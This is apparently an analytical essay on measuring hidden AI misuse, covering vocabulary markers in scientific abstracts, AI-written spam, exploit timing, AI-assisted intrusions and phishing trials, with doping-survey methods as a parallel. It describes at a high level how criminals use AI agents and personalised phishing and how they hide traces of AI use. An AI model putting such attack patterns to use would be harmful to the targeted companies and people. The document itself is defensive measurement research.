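The Athlete Biological Passport works because a drug has to change an athlete's blood in order to help. An equivalent for AI misuse would be something that AI has to change in order to be useful, and that people other than the misuser can measure. A good marker would pass four tests:

- AI shifts it by enough to stand out from ordinary variation.
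- Data from before AI show what it looked like without AI.
- Researchers can measure the other things that shift it.
- An actor who hid the shift would lose the benefit of using AI.

A trace is harder to hide when removing it also removes the benefit. A doping athlete who brings the total amount of haemoglobin in the body back to normal, for example, loses the extra oxygen. Writers can remove traces of style, such as a chatbot's favourite words, and keep everything else the chatbot contributed. Traces of output, such as the speed of an attack or the number of simultaneous targets, are harder to give up. A criminal who uses AI to rob 40 companies at once can't look like someone robbing two without losing most of the money.

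### Measuring undeclared AI use in scientific papers

The best-developed research on hidden AI use is about scientists, most of whom are doing nothing harmful. Readers can rarely tell from one abstract whether a chatbot helped write it, but a change in vocabulary is visible across millions of abstracts.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applies the logic of excess mortality, which compares deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years, to word use. It calculates the share of abstracts that contained each word in each year, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It then extends the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's share in 2024 if ChatGPT had never appeared.

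"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted but was still rare. "Potential" is more useful for estimating prevalence, because the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. If nothing else explains the excess, AI helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "potential", so the researchers also counted abstracts with at least one word from a longer list. A list of 291 rare words gave a minimum of 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common words gave 13.4%. They averaged the two to get a final figure of 13.5%. Like M1 in the blood studies, this figure is a minimum and doesn't identify any individual.

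To check for other causes, the researchers also compared the 2024 rise with earlier changes in vocabulary. Vocabulary changes whenever science takes up a new topic, and words such as "pandemic" rose sharply from 2020. Nearly all of those words described subject matter, while nearly all the words that rose in 2024 were matters of style. Between 2013 and 2019, no single word exceeded its predicted share by even one percentage point.

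Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the minimum and applied it to nearly 1.2 million full papers. Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word, and p the share that would have contained it without AI. Then

share using AI ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but AI could only add the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17 in 67 of those, or 25%, must have had help from AI. With a long list of words instead of one, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one word on the list, so this minimum gets close to the true share of abstracts written with AI help.

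This method gives 31% for abstracts published in 2024, more than twice the earlier minimum, although the two studies used different collections of papers. By December 2025, the estimate had reached 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers, with a standard error of 3 points. A full paper counts if AI helped with any part of it. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

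In simulations, the estimates came within 2 points of the truth, but simulations can't test the main assumption that human vocabulary would have continued on its 2018–2022 trend. People may have picked up words from chatbots, which would make the estimate too high, or started avoiding words they associate with chatbots, which would make it too low. Holzwarth and colleagues take some reassurance from a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

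Another approach uses reference curves for both AI-written and human text, much as M2 uses a curve for doped blood. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model produce text, measured its word frequencies, and found the mixture of human and machine text that best fit each month's papers. They estimated that AI had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. When they tested the method on known mixtures, the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. The method also gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, when the true figure must have been close to zero.

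The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows which models and prompts real writers use. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams used it on the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%. The blood studies had a similar problem, because nobody knew the real doses.

Group-level estimates also count clumsy AI users better than careful ones, even when nobody is trying to catch them. Kobak and colleagues found minimum rates of AI use of about 5% in Britain and Australia and about 20% in China, South Korea and Taiwan. People writing in a second language may well use AI more. But the researchers also suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words, and that the true rate everywhere may be closer to the highest minimums they found, where use is most naive.

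### How a marker loses its value

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several similar words began to appear less often in scientific abstracts soon after people pointed them out in early 2024. "Significant", which chatbots also favour, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that some researchers had started choosing among a model's outputs or editing them.

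*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, found the same rise and fall but favours a different explanation. The models themselves may have stopped producing the well-known words. Authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would presumably have cut all of those words, yet only some declined. Either way, an analyst who relied on "delve" would have concluded that AI use had fallen by 2026. Other changes, such as denser word choice and a wider vocabulary, did not reverse, and nobody had been trying to hide them.

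A marker that is becoming less reliable can make AI use appear to level off. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. Growth had levelled off during 2024, which they say could mean that most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or that newer models wrote in a way that was harder to recognise. Holzwarth and colleagues used hundreds of words as markers in biomedical papers, and their estimates kept rising throughout 2025.

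Analysts can postpone the problem by using many features, including common ones that few people notice, and regularly checking which still work. Geng and Trotta recommend paying more attention to words that were already frequent, including those that have become less common because models avoid them.

Misusers have more reason than scientists to remove such traces. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, Microsoft found emoji and conversational comments in code from a group it calls Coral Sleet. Google found a zero-day script with tutorial-style comments in May 2026. These traces are useful clues to AI use, but their absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

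### The machine-written share of malicious email

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to apply group-level estimation to crime. They trained detectors to recognise AI-written text and studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They could not be certain whether a person or an AI had written a given email. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they treated all emails sent before ChatGPT's release as human-written, so any of those that the detector flagged counted as false positives.

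Suppose a detector flags 2% of the old emails and 50% of the new ones. Even if it never misses an AI-written email, AI must have written (50 − 2) / (100 − 2), or 49%, of the new ones. If tests on known AI-written emails show that it catches only 80%, the estimate rises to (50 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 62%. This is the same calculation as for the word "these", with the detector's verdict in place of the word.

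By April 2025, a detector attributed 51% of the spam to AI but only 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer. The lower figure could mean that these fraudsters have less use for AI, since they send few messages and choose their targets with care. It could also mean that they edit the model's output more thoroughly, so the detector misses more of it.

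Both figures are percentages of emails, not of criminals. If one spammer in ten used AI and sent ten times as many emails as each of the others, AI would account for 53% of all spam. The study also covers only emails that somebody had recognised as unwanted or malicious, so it describes part of the detected record.

The research suggests that attackers used AI to improve their English while keeping their old tactics. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but they were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which Barracuda compares to the way marketers test different wordings.

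### From a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation

When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers race to exploit it before customers install the fix. AI could speed up that work considerably, and attackers who waited would lose victims as customers updated. The time between disclosure and first known exploitation therefore looks like a promising marker of skilled AI use. It also matters to defenders, who take a median of about 20 days to test and deploy a fix, according to the security company StackHawk.

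The best-known series is the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard by Sergej Epp, the security chief at Sysdig. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that it covers 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, and that the median interval fell from 771 days for 2018 to 84 days for 2021. Most of that fall can't have been due to chatbots, because ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022. To attribute later falls to AI, researchers would have to show that they go beyond a trend that was already steep.

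The early figures are also doubtful. *Zero Day Clock* (jericho.blog, 2026) objects that almost nobody was systematically tracking exploited flaws in 2018, and that VulnCheck, which supplies some of the data, did not exist until 2021. If nobody was looking when attackers first used a flaw, the first recorded use may be years after the actual one. Some of the apparent acceleration could then come from closer tracking.

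The latest figures have the opposite problem, because they cover only flaws that somebody has already exploited. According to Tom's Hardware, 60% to 70% of the flaws from 2021 had no known exploit on the day of disclosure, compared with 25% of the most recent ones, all of which were exploited within six weeks. But a flaw announced this autumn that will first be attacked in two years isn't in the chart yet.

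If attackers never changed, and always exploited half of these flaws after one month and the other half after 25 months, the average would be 13 months. But for flaws from the past year, only the quick half would have shown up so far, so the average would be one month. A fairer series would measure the share of all disclosed flaws that had a known exploit within, say, 30 days, in the same way for every year.

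Averages can also mislead because a few very early attacks can pull them down. In *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly report based largely on break-ins investigated by its Mandiant unit, Google Cloud estimates that the mean time to exploitation has fallen to −7 days, so that exploitation now routinely begins before there is a fix. But the mean would be −7 days even if attackers exploited nine out of ten flaws five days after the fix, provided they exploited the tenth 115 days before it.

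The Zero Day Clock captures skilled attackers least well because it tracks only publicly visible exploits. It carries a warning that private or state-owned exploits may exist earlier. If a spy agency used AI to find a flaw in January and someone else announced and exploited it in June, the clock would start in June.

### What happens after the break-in

The time from entry to theft more directly reflects what an attacker gains from AI. In December 2026, Microsoft published a case involving an internet service provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruder was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. The intruder also planted remote-control scripts on three more servers within 13 minutes. Collecting data, spreading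 to new servers and setting up communication routes all overlapped.

Microsoft connected the attack to AI because the compromised servers contacted an address that hosted the console of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for authorised security testing. This showed that the attacker had the tool, but Microsoft says it does not show how the attacker and the AI divided the work. The timings could also be slightly generous, because the attacker may have run earlier commands that were not recovered.

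A fast attack on its own isn't strong evidence of AI, since a prepared script can also finish in minutes if everything goes to plan. In this case, the intruder repeatedly changed accounts, ports, tools and routes after failures, and when direct connections to the outside failed, it built an internal relay within minutes. How quickly an attacker recovers from an unexpected failure may therefore be a better marker than total speed, because an ordinary script would stop or repeat itself, and a person would need time to think. Few published series measure recovery time, but investigators could extract it from the command records of older break-ins.

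The biggest acceleration in the M-Trends data shows how easily a non-AI cause can look like AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to others. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the faster hand-offs to reorganisation, although the period begins almost exactly when ChatGPT appeared. The specialists now work directly with the groups that take over, instead of advertising access on underground markets.

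Speed is also little help in detecting AI use by attackers who aren't trying to be fast, since a spy could use AI at every step and still take a year. M-Trends contrasts criminals, who optimise for speed, with espionage groups, who optimise for staying in place. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware have remained in networks for nearly 400 days. In 2025 the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working under cover as IT staff.

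The number of victims per group is harder to keep low without losing the benefit of AI. The attacker who compromised more than 600 firewalls in just over five weeks averaged more than 15 a day. TechBriefly (2026) notes that this scale previously required a larger and more capable team. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliate whose AI agents took data from a software company's customers also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But that affiliate got in through one supplier, and breaching a supplier makes victims of all its customers at once, whether or not AI is involved. Analysts should therefore count separate break-ins rather than everyone whose data was stolen.

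CyberInsider reports that researchers at Cisco Talos found a list of about 170,000 web addresses on a server left exposed by a Chinese-speaking group that uses AI-assisted tools. The length of the list isn't evidence of AI use, because collecting addresses was easy long before AI, and it doesn't show how many sites the group broke into.

Any count per group depends on knowing which attacks the same group carried out. Anthropic says an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind it. If investigators mistake one AI-assisted group for five, the number of victims per group will look ordinary.

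How quickly a group replaces detected malware could also be a marker. Security companies know when they began to detect a piece of malware and when they first saw its replacement. The gap between those dates should have been unusually short for the Russian espionage group that automated this rebuilding. A group that waited longer would spend the extra time using tools that defenders can recognise. But researchers can't measure the gap until they find the new version, and the better the rebuilding works, the longer that takes.

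### Fraud, influence and biology

In fraud and influence operations, the equivalent of victims per group is the number of messages, accounts or conversations that one operator can sustain. Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers use AI to scale up fraudulent identities, and that a group it calls Jasper Sleet uses AI to get hired, stay hired and misuse its access. One person can attend only so many job interviews and answer only so many colleagues in a week. If one operator appears to hold 30 jobs, that operator either has help from AI or is really a team. Telling the two apart requires evidence about staffing, which investigators usually lack.

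Skilled AI use could also leave a trace in the range of languages a group uses. A small group that suddenly runs convincing scams in 12 languages can't hide the change without giving up most of its new audiences. It could have hired translators or used older translation software, so an analyst would want to check whether the writing is as good in the rare languages as in the common ones. The analyst couldn't check this with the Barracuda data, because most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

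Writing quality mainly reveals AI use by people who write badly without it. A fraudster who already writes like a professional may save hours with AI without changing the text in any way a reader would notice.

Biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline for comparison. Suppose that without AI there would be one serious attempt every ten years, and that AI triples the rate. The chance of seeing no attempts in five years would be 61% without AI and 22% with it. Five years without an attempt would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made no difference, and a clear signal would emerge only after several attacks.

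### Grading the candidates

| Candidate marker | Does AI shift it? | Is there a pre-AI baseline? | Are other causes measurable? | Does hiding it cost the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite words, code comments | Yes, but the traces change with the model | Good for text, weaker for malware | Partly | No |
| Quality of scam writing | Yes for weak writers, little for good ones | Good for email | Partly | Mostly |
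| Disclosure to exploitation | Probably | Poor for early years | Poorly | Yes, for attackers racing a fix |
| Entry to theft | Yes | Fair | Partly | Yes for fast criminals, no for patient spies |
| Recovery from failed steps | Probably | In old case files, mostly uncollected | Partly | Yes |
| Break-ins per group at one time | Yes | Fair for groups with a known history | Partly | Yes |
| Speed of retooling | Yes, in at least one case | Fair | Partly | Yes |
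| Messages or identities per operator | Probably | Fair | Poorly, because team size is unknown | Yes |
| Range of languages | Probably | Fair | Partly | Yes |
| Biological attacks | Unknown | Almost no events | No | Not applicable |

These grades are judgements, and better data could change several of them. The most promising markers are how many break-ins happen at once and how quickly the attacker recovers from failure. Both work best for detecting criminals who want to attack many targets quickly. None of the candidate markers would help much in detecting a skilled intelligence service that uses AI to understand one target in depth.

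### Comparing known groups with their own past

Security companies track some attack groups for years, so they could compare each group with its own past, much as an athlete's passport does. Suppose a group took 40, 52, 36 and 47 hours from entry to theft in its first four known attacks, and then took 3. If groups in general take between 2 and 200 hours, the latest attack is within the usual range but far faster than this group's earlier ones. As in sport, such a result would justify a closer look but would not prove anything.

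The comparison assumes that the group remains the same. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates appear to have their own tools and ways of working within one operation, so a single new member could make the whole group look faster. Infrastructure sometimes helps investigators keep track of an actor. In the Microsoft case, the attacker replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of Artex on the same server, so Microsoft could follow the actor through the change of tools.

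If a company began tracking a group in 2025, the group may already have been using AI, in which case its personal range will reflect AI-assisted work. The most useful histories therefore start before late 2022. But those histories belong to groups that investigators have caught and recognised several times, so they poorly represent groups that are good at hiding.

False alarms would accumulate here as they do in sport. A company that checked five markers for 300 groups every quarter would make 6,000 comparisons a year. If each had a 1% chance of a false flag, the company would flag about 60 changes in behaviour a year that hadn't happened.

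### An excess of fast intrusions

An analyst who pools intrusions doesn't need to know who was behind each one. In an invented example, a security company investigates 200 comparable intrusions in a year. In its records from before AI, intruders took data within an hour of entry in 2% of cases, so it expects 4 such cases but finds 30. Chance would usually produce between 1 and 8, which leaves 22 to 29 unexplained, or 11% to 14.5% of all the intrusions.

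The 30 fast intrusions don't show that AI was behind at least 11% of all the intrusions, because a ready-made kit with no AI in it could lead to the same total. If half of the intruders had bought the same kit, and it finished within an hour in 28% of cases, the kit would account for 28 fast intrusions and the other 100 intruders for 2.

Better logging could also produce the same excess. Perhaps 15% of intrusions were always this fast, but the older logs usually recorded only the day of the theft, so investigators could establish the exact time for just 4 in every 30 fast cases. Once companies installed more detailed logs, all 30 would appear in the data as fast, even though the attackers had changed nothing.

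Logging can also distort the figures in the other direction. Google Cloud describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. If an intruder has been inside for 400 days, the oldest surviving record may date from 310 days after the real entry, so the intrusion will look much faster than it was. If companies started keeping logs for longer, attackers would appear to slow down.

Analysts can test for some of these causes. They can compare intrusions that used the kit with those that didn't, and they can cut the new logs down to the old logs' level of detail and count again. They can also time a step that AI shouldn't affect, such as the delay before a victim's staff respond to an automatic alert. If that delay has changed as much as the attacks have, a change in measurement is the more likely explanation. Faiss and colleagues used athletes in non-endurance events as their comparison group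 for the same reason.

### What controlled trials could add

Even if AI explained the whole excess, 11% to 14.5% would be a minimum, because some AI-assisted intrusions take longer than an hour. To turn the minimum into an estimate, researchers would need a reference curve for attackers who use AI. They could run a controlled trial to get one, timing authorised testers as they try to break into a practice network and letting a randomly chosen half use AI.

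If 40% of the AI-assisted testers finished within an hour, the estimate for the 200 intrusions would be (15 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 34%. The estimate would be 72% if only 20% finished within an hour, and 17% if 80% did. It depends heavily on whether the testers resemble the real attackers and use similar AI. A trial with last year's models would probably make AI-assisted attacks look slower than they are, which would make the estimate too high.

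Phishing has the clearest trials of this kind, because researchers can count how many people click a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email. Ordinary scam emails taken from online databases got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had improved got 56%.

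A fraudster who would otherwise have sent an ordinary scam email could multiply the click rate by 4.5 with AI. An expert's click rate would rise from 54% to 56% at most, and a difference that small could be chance. The expert might still gain a great deal, since AI could write thousands of these emails in the time a person takes to write a few. That gain would show up in the number of emails, so researchers who measured only the click rate would wrongly conclude that AI does nothing for skilled people.

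In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which had 7,700 participants, researchers used each person's email address to search the web for personal information and had a model write an email based on it. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the advantage came from the personal information and not from the model's prose. The cost of personalising was minimal. The number of personalised messages per operator might therefore be a good marker for fraud, since personalising them used to require hours of human research.

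Trials with novices are easier to run than trials with experts, because there are more novices and they have more room to improve. But this estimate is supposed to cover skilled misusers, who have their own tools and, in some cases, have spent months learning how to get the most from a model. They differ from both typical novices and typical paid testers, so a novice's curve could be much too high or much too low for them.

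There is no series of biological attacks to analyze, so researchers have to rely mostly on trials. They can randomly assign people to use a model or ordinary search tools, and compare how many in each group complete harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory steps. If few people succeed, the trial needs to be large. For example, it would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. The trial would measure how much AI helps someone who tries, but not how many people are trying.

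### Releases, bans and outages

Researchers can't assign real criminals to use AI or go without it, but events sometimes allow a similar comparison. The studies of scientific papers and malicious email all use text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline for later text. This works because hardly anyone had a comparable tool before the release and a great many people had one soon after.

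Later releases are less clear-cut because people adopt a new model gradually, most already have an older one, and the effects can take time to appear. Scientific papers, for instance, may take a year to be published. Attack frameworks are also hard to interpret because they package AI agents together with conventional hacking tools. Martin notes that one such framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the NCSC has named five similar frameworks. If fast intrusions jump after such a release, we can't tell from the date alone how much of the jump comes from the AI and how much from the packaging.

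The reverse experiment, withdrawing a tool, is hard to interpret. In late November 2026, ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, which it had acquired two months earlier, because attackers were abusing it. By 1 December, the attacker in the Microsoft case had already moved to the modified version of Artex. A drop in sightings of CyberStrikeAI would partly reflect people changing tools, and copies of open-source software keep working after the maker abandons it.

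When a provider bans a group, investigators can check whether its attacks slow down. If its victims per week fall by half while those of similar groups stay level, some of its pace probably depended on that provider. But this check only works for groups the provider has found. A banned group also learns that it has been noticed, and may attack less for that reason alone.

Outages affect everyone who uses a service, including people the provider has never suspected. Suppose a security company normally sees 100 automated attacks an hour and a popular model goes down for three hours. If a fifth of the attacks depend on that model, the company should see about 240 instead of 300. Chance would usually move the total by no more than about 34 either way, so a drop of 60 would stand out. Attackers who run their own models or can quickly switch providers would carry on, so the drop gives only a minimum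 for the share of attacks that use AI.

The counts are much smaller for skilled attackers. If the company sees five attacks an hour from groups it considers skilled, it would expect 15 during the outage. It could not detect a fall to 12, because chance alone could produce anything from about 8 to 23. Over twenty such outages, it would see about 240 attacks instead of the expected 300. That would be enough to detect the groups' dependence on the model, if the same share of them relied on it throughout.

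## Surveys that protect the respondent

Researchers can also estimate hidden behaviour by asking people about it, but an honest answer could end an athlete's career or put a fraudster in prison. Randomized response, the method used at Daegu, reduces that risk by masking each answer.

### How chance hides an answer

Warner proposed the original design in 1965. As Ulrich and colleagues describe it, each respondent throws a die that nobody else sees to determine which of two opposite questions to answer, such as "Have you ever used illicit drugs?" or "Have you never used illicit drugs?" The researcher hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know which question the respondent answered.

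Let p be the chance of getting the "ever used" question, λ the share of people who say yes, and π the true share of drug users. Then

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If the die selects "ever used" two times in three and 40% of people say yes, the estimate is (2/5 − 1/3) / (1/3), or 20%.

Both of Warner's questions mention drugs, so a wary respondent may suspect a trick. In 1969 Greenberg and three colleagues replaced one of them with a harmless question that has a known rate of "yes" answers, such as whether a relative was born in the first half of the year. In this unrelated-question design, p is the chance of getting the sensitive question and π_N is the rate of "yes" answers to the neutral one:

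π = (λ − (1 − p) × π_N) / p

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

√( λ(1 − λ) / (n × p²) )

where n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents, a true rate of 20% and p at two-thirds, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the unrelated question and 4.6 for Warner's design. A direct question that everyone answered truthfully would have a standard error of 1.3 points. Warner's design therefore needs more than four times as many people as the unrelated question for the same precision.

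### The 2011 championships

Ulrich and colleagues used the unrelated question method at Daegu and Doha. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The probability of getting the doping question, p, was therefore about 0.671, and the neutral rate, the probability of a "yes" to the birthday question, was about 0.5.

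A machine error lost one of the 1,203 answers from Daegu. Of the remaining 1,202 athletes, 45.8%, or about 550, said yes. About 395 athletes should have received the birthday question, and about half of them, 198, should have said yes. That leaves 352 "yes" answers from the other 807 athletes, who should have received the doping question, or just under 44%. The published estimate is 43.6%, with a 95% interval from 39.4% to 47.9%. The estimate for Doha is 57.1% (52.4–61.8%).

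This design protects respondents less than it seems to. If 43.6% of athletes dope, an athlete who says yes has an 80% chance of being a doper, compared with 13% for one who says no. Nobody could prove anything from a single answer, but a doper who works out these odds will see that "no" is always the safer reply.

In their *Appendix* (2017), Ulrich and colleagues calculated what the true rate at Daegu would have been if some athletes had not followed the instructions:

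| Kind of noncompliance | True rate, if the survey gave 43.6% |
|---|---|
| 20% of dopers lie when they get the doping question | 54.6% |
| 20% of dopers switch to the birthday question | 48.6% |
| 20% of all athletes answer at random | 42.1% |
| 20% of all athletes automatically say no | 60.9% |
| 20% of all athletes automatically say yes | 23.4% |

Most of these errors would make the survey's figure too low or barely change it. Automatic "yes" answers would make it too high, and there was some sign of them. Athletes had to tap "yes" twice to get through the opening screens, so hurried ones may have kept tapping it. The fastest 30% at Daegu said yes about 65% of the time, compared with 38% for the rest. Taken at face value, the fast group's answers would mean that 72% of them were doping.

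When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% of respondents, the estimates fell to 31.4% at Daegu and 49.1% at Doha. Removing the fastest half gave 29.9% and 45.2%, the basis for their claim of "at least" 30% and 45%. These are reasonable minimums if the slower athletes' remaining errors were mostly lies by dopers, but response times can't show whether someone read the question.

### A second survey with a much lower answer

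The researchers also tried a method called the single sample count at the same events. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true. The answers 0 and 5 shared a button so that a doper for whom all five statements were true would not be exposed.

At Daegu, the same athletes completed both surveys in random order, and at Doha, each athlete received one of the two at random. Differences between the athletes therefore can't plausibly explain the gap between the results.

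If everyone followed the instructions, clean athletes would average two true statements and dopers three. Even with the shared button counted as zero, the overall average should be at least 2. It was 1.80 at Daegu and 1.95 at Doha, so the original analysis of the counts produced negative doping rates, and the researchers delayed publishing them.

Petróczi, an author of the first paper, published a new analysis with colleagues in 2022. One sixteenth of athletes, or 6.25%, should have pressed the shared button whether or not they doped, but at Daegu 12.8% did. This was strong evidence of noncompliance, and the researchers compared several models of what the noncompliant athletes had done. In the best-fitting model, 31.9% of athletes ignored the true count and chose at random among the three lowest options, and 21.2% of athletes doped.

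The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. In the corrected results (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2023, *Corrigendum*), the other models put doping at Daegu between 0% and 1.3%. They fitted the answers less well, but Petróczi and colleagues did not always choose the best-fitting model. At Doha, that model implied that nobody doped, which they considered unlikely, so they used the next best, which gave 10.6%.

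Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the count-based analysis failed an obvious check. At Doha both surveys had also asked about vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide. The unrelated-question survey estimated that 70.1% of athletes used them, close to the 69% for men and 71% for women in a review of other studies, while the count-based analysis estimated 8.6%.

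Ulrich and colleagues suspected that athletes had lost count. They had to keep a running total in their heads and then enter it on another screen. The 2023 paper therefore replaced the assumption that some athletes picked a low number at random with the assumption that each true statement had some chance of going uncounted. The same answers then gave much higher rates:

| Question | Unrelated question | Without the fastest 30% | Counts, 2022 model | Counts, 2023 model |
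|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doping, Daegu | 43.6% | 31.4% | 21.2% | 36.7% |
| Doping, Doha | 57.1% | 49.1% | 10.6% | 39.9% |
| Supplements, Doha | 70.1% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 55.3% |

The 2022 model fits the Daegu answers better, while the 2023 model fits both sets of Doha answers better. Ulrich and colleagues calculated the answers that 1,000 athletes would give if 55% of them doped and they counted only three quarters of the true statements. The 2022 model fitted those answers very closely, but its estimate of doping was only 11.2%.

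### What the supplement question can show

The supplement question is good evidence that the 2022 analysis of the Doha counts went badly wrong. The method missed seven in eight users of a legal product, so it could easily have missed most dopers too.

The supplement estimate is weaker evidence that the unrelated question measured doping correctly, because athletes who are honest about vitamins may still lie about EPO. A common behaviour is also an insensitive test for automatic "yes" answers. If 10% of athletes had answered that way, the true rate of supplement use would have been 64% instead of 70%, and both figures are within the range that other studies found. A better check would add a question to which almost everyone's true answer is no. If the survey then found that 8% of athletes had visited Antarctica that year, the researchers would know that some "yes" answers were false.

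A British study that Petróczi and colleagues describe used both methods. It found similar rates for supplements with hormone-boosting effects, 62.6% with the count and 59.4% with the unrelated question, but the rates for doping were 12.8% and 55.4%. So the count can produce a low doping figure even when its supplement figure looks sensible. Either athletes hid doping more often when they had to count, or the unrelated question produced false admissions, and the supplement results don't show which.

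A range of roughly 20% to 45% seems fairer for Daegu than any single estimate. The blood samples suggested that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping, which is hard to reconcile with the models that put doping near zero. The range is too wide to tell whether doping had risen or fallen by a third, but even its lower end is about 40 times the share of positive tests.

### What pooling the studies adds

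Masking individual answers appears to draw out some admissions. Petróczi and colleagues cite a study of German elite athletes in which 0.2% admitted doping when researchers asked directly and 6.8% did so under randomized response. About 7% admitted using illegal drugs under either method, so the athletes apparently needed protection only for the question that threatened their careers.

Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues combined 34 studies of this kind, with 46,052 participants, in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*. They estimated past-year doping among competitive athletes at 14.1% in samples covering several sports and 12.7% in samples from a single sport. Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026) give a combined figure of 14.3% in *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes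 Subject to Drug Testing* reports that 6.5% to 9.2% of elite American athletes admitted past-year use when surveyed directly.

The pooled figures have the same problems as the individual surveys. In one common design, a random draw determines whether people are told to answer the doping question honestly or to say yes regardless. Fewer than half of the studies estimated noncompliance, often by running two versions of the survey with different odds in the draw. In those studies, noncompliance averaged 28.8% and ranged from 0% to 64.9%.

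Suppose a survey about doping tells a quarter of one group of athletes and half of another to say yes regardless of the truth, and 25% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes. Telling an extra 25% of athletes to say yes raised the rate by only 15 points, so 60% of athletes are clean and say yes when told to. A quarter of that 60% accounts for 15 points of the first group's 25%, and the other 10 points are athletes who admit doping. The remaining 30% of athletes always say no. They may be dopers protecting themselves or clean athletes who dislike saying that they doped, so the true doping rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

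For studies like this, Sagoe and colleagues used the midpoint, which here would be 25%. This assumes that half of the people who always say no are dopers, a convenient assumption that the data can't confirm.

In a 2026 review, Petróczi and colleagues advise treating results as "bounded indicators rather than definitive rates". They say such surveys can show whether doping is more than negligible or is changing within one population, but can't support an exact figure. They also note that most estimates lie between 0% and 20%. That is weak evidence against the high figures from 2011 because, as Ulrich and colleagues point out, the other studies mostly covered regional or national events. The review shares several authors with the 2022 paper, so it isn't an independent verdict on the dispute.

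Even just tracking a trend requires large samples. If doping rose from 20% to 25% between two unrelated-question surveys of 1,200 athletes each, researchers could not reliably distinguish the rise from chance. Tracking a trend also requires the share of respondents who ignore the instructions to stay about the same.

### Surveys of hidden AI use

Researchers have already used indirect surveys to study students who cheat with AI. Cheating on coursework is very different from intrusion or fraud, but students also have a reason to hide it, and universities know who their students are.

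The list experiment is a popular method. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 1.59, the estimated rate of the sensitive behaviour is 9%. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to language models' own answers, states its two assumptions: adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people answer the others, and people report the total truthfully. Unlike the count at Daegu, the list experiment doesn't require a known rate for the harmless statements, because the comparison group supplies it. If both groups lose count equally often on the harmless statements, most of that error cancels.

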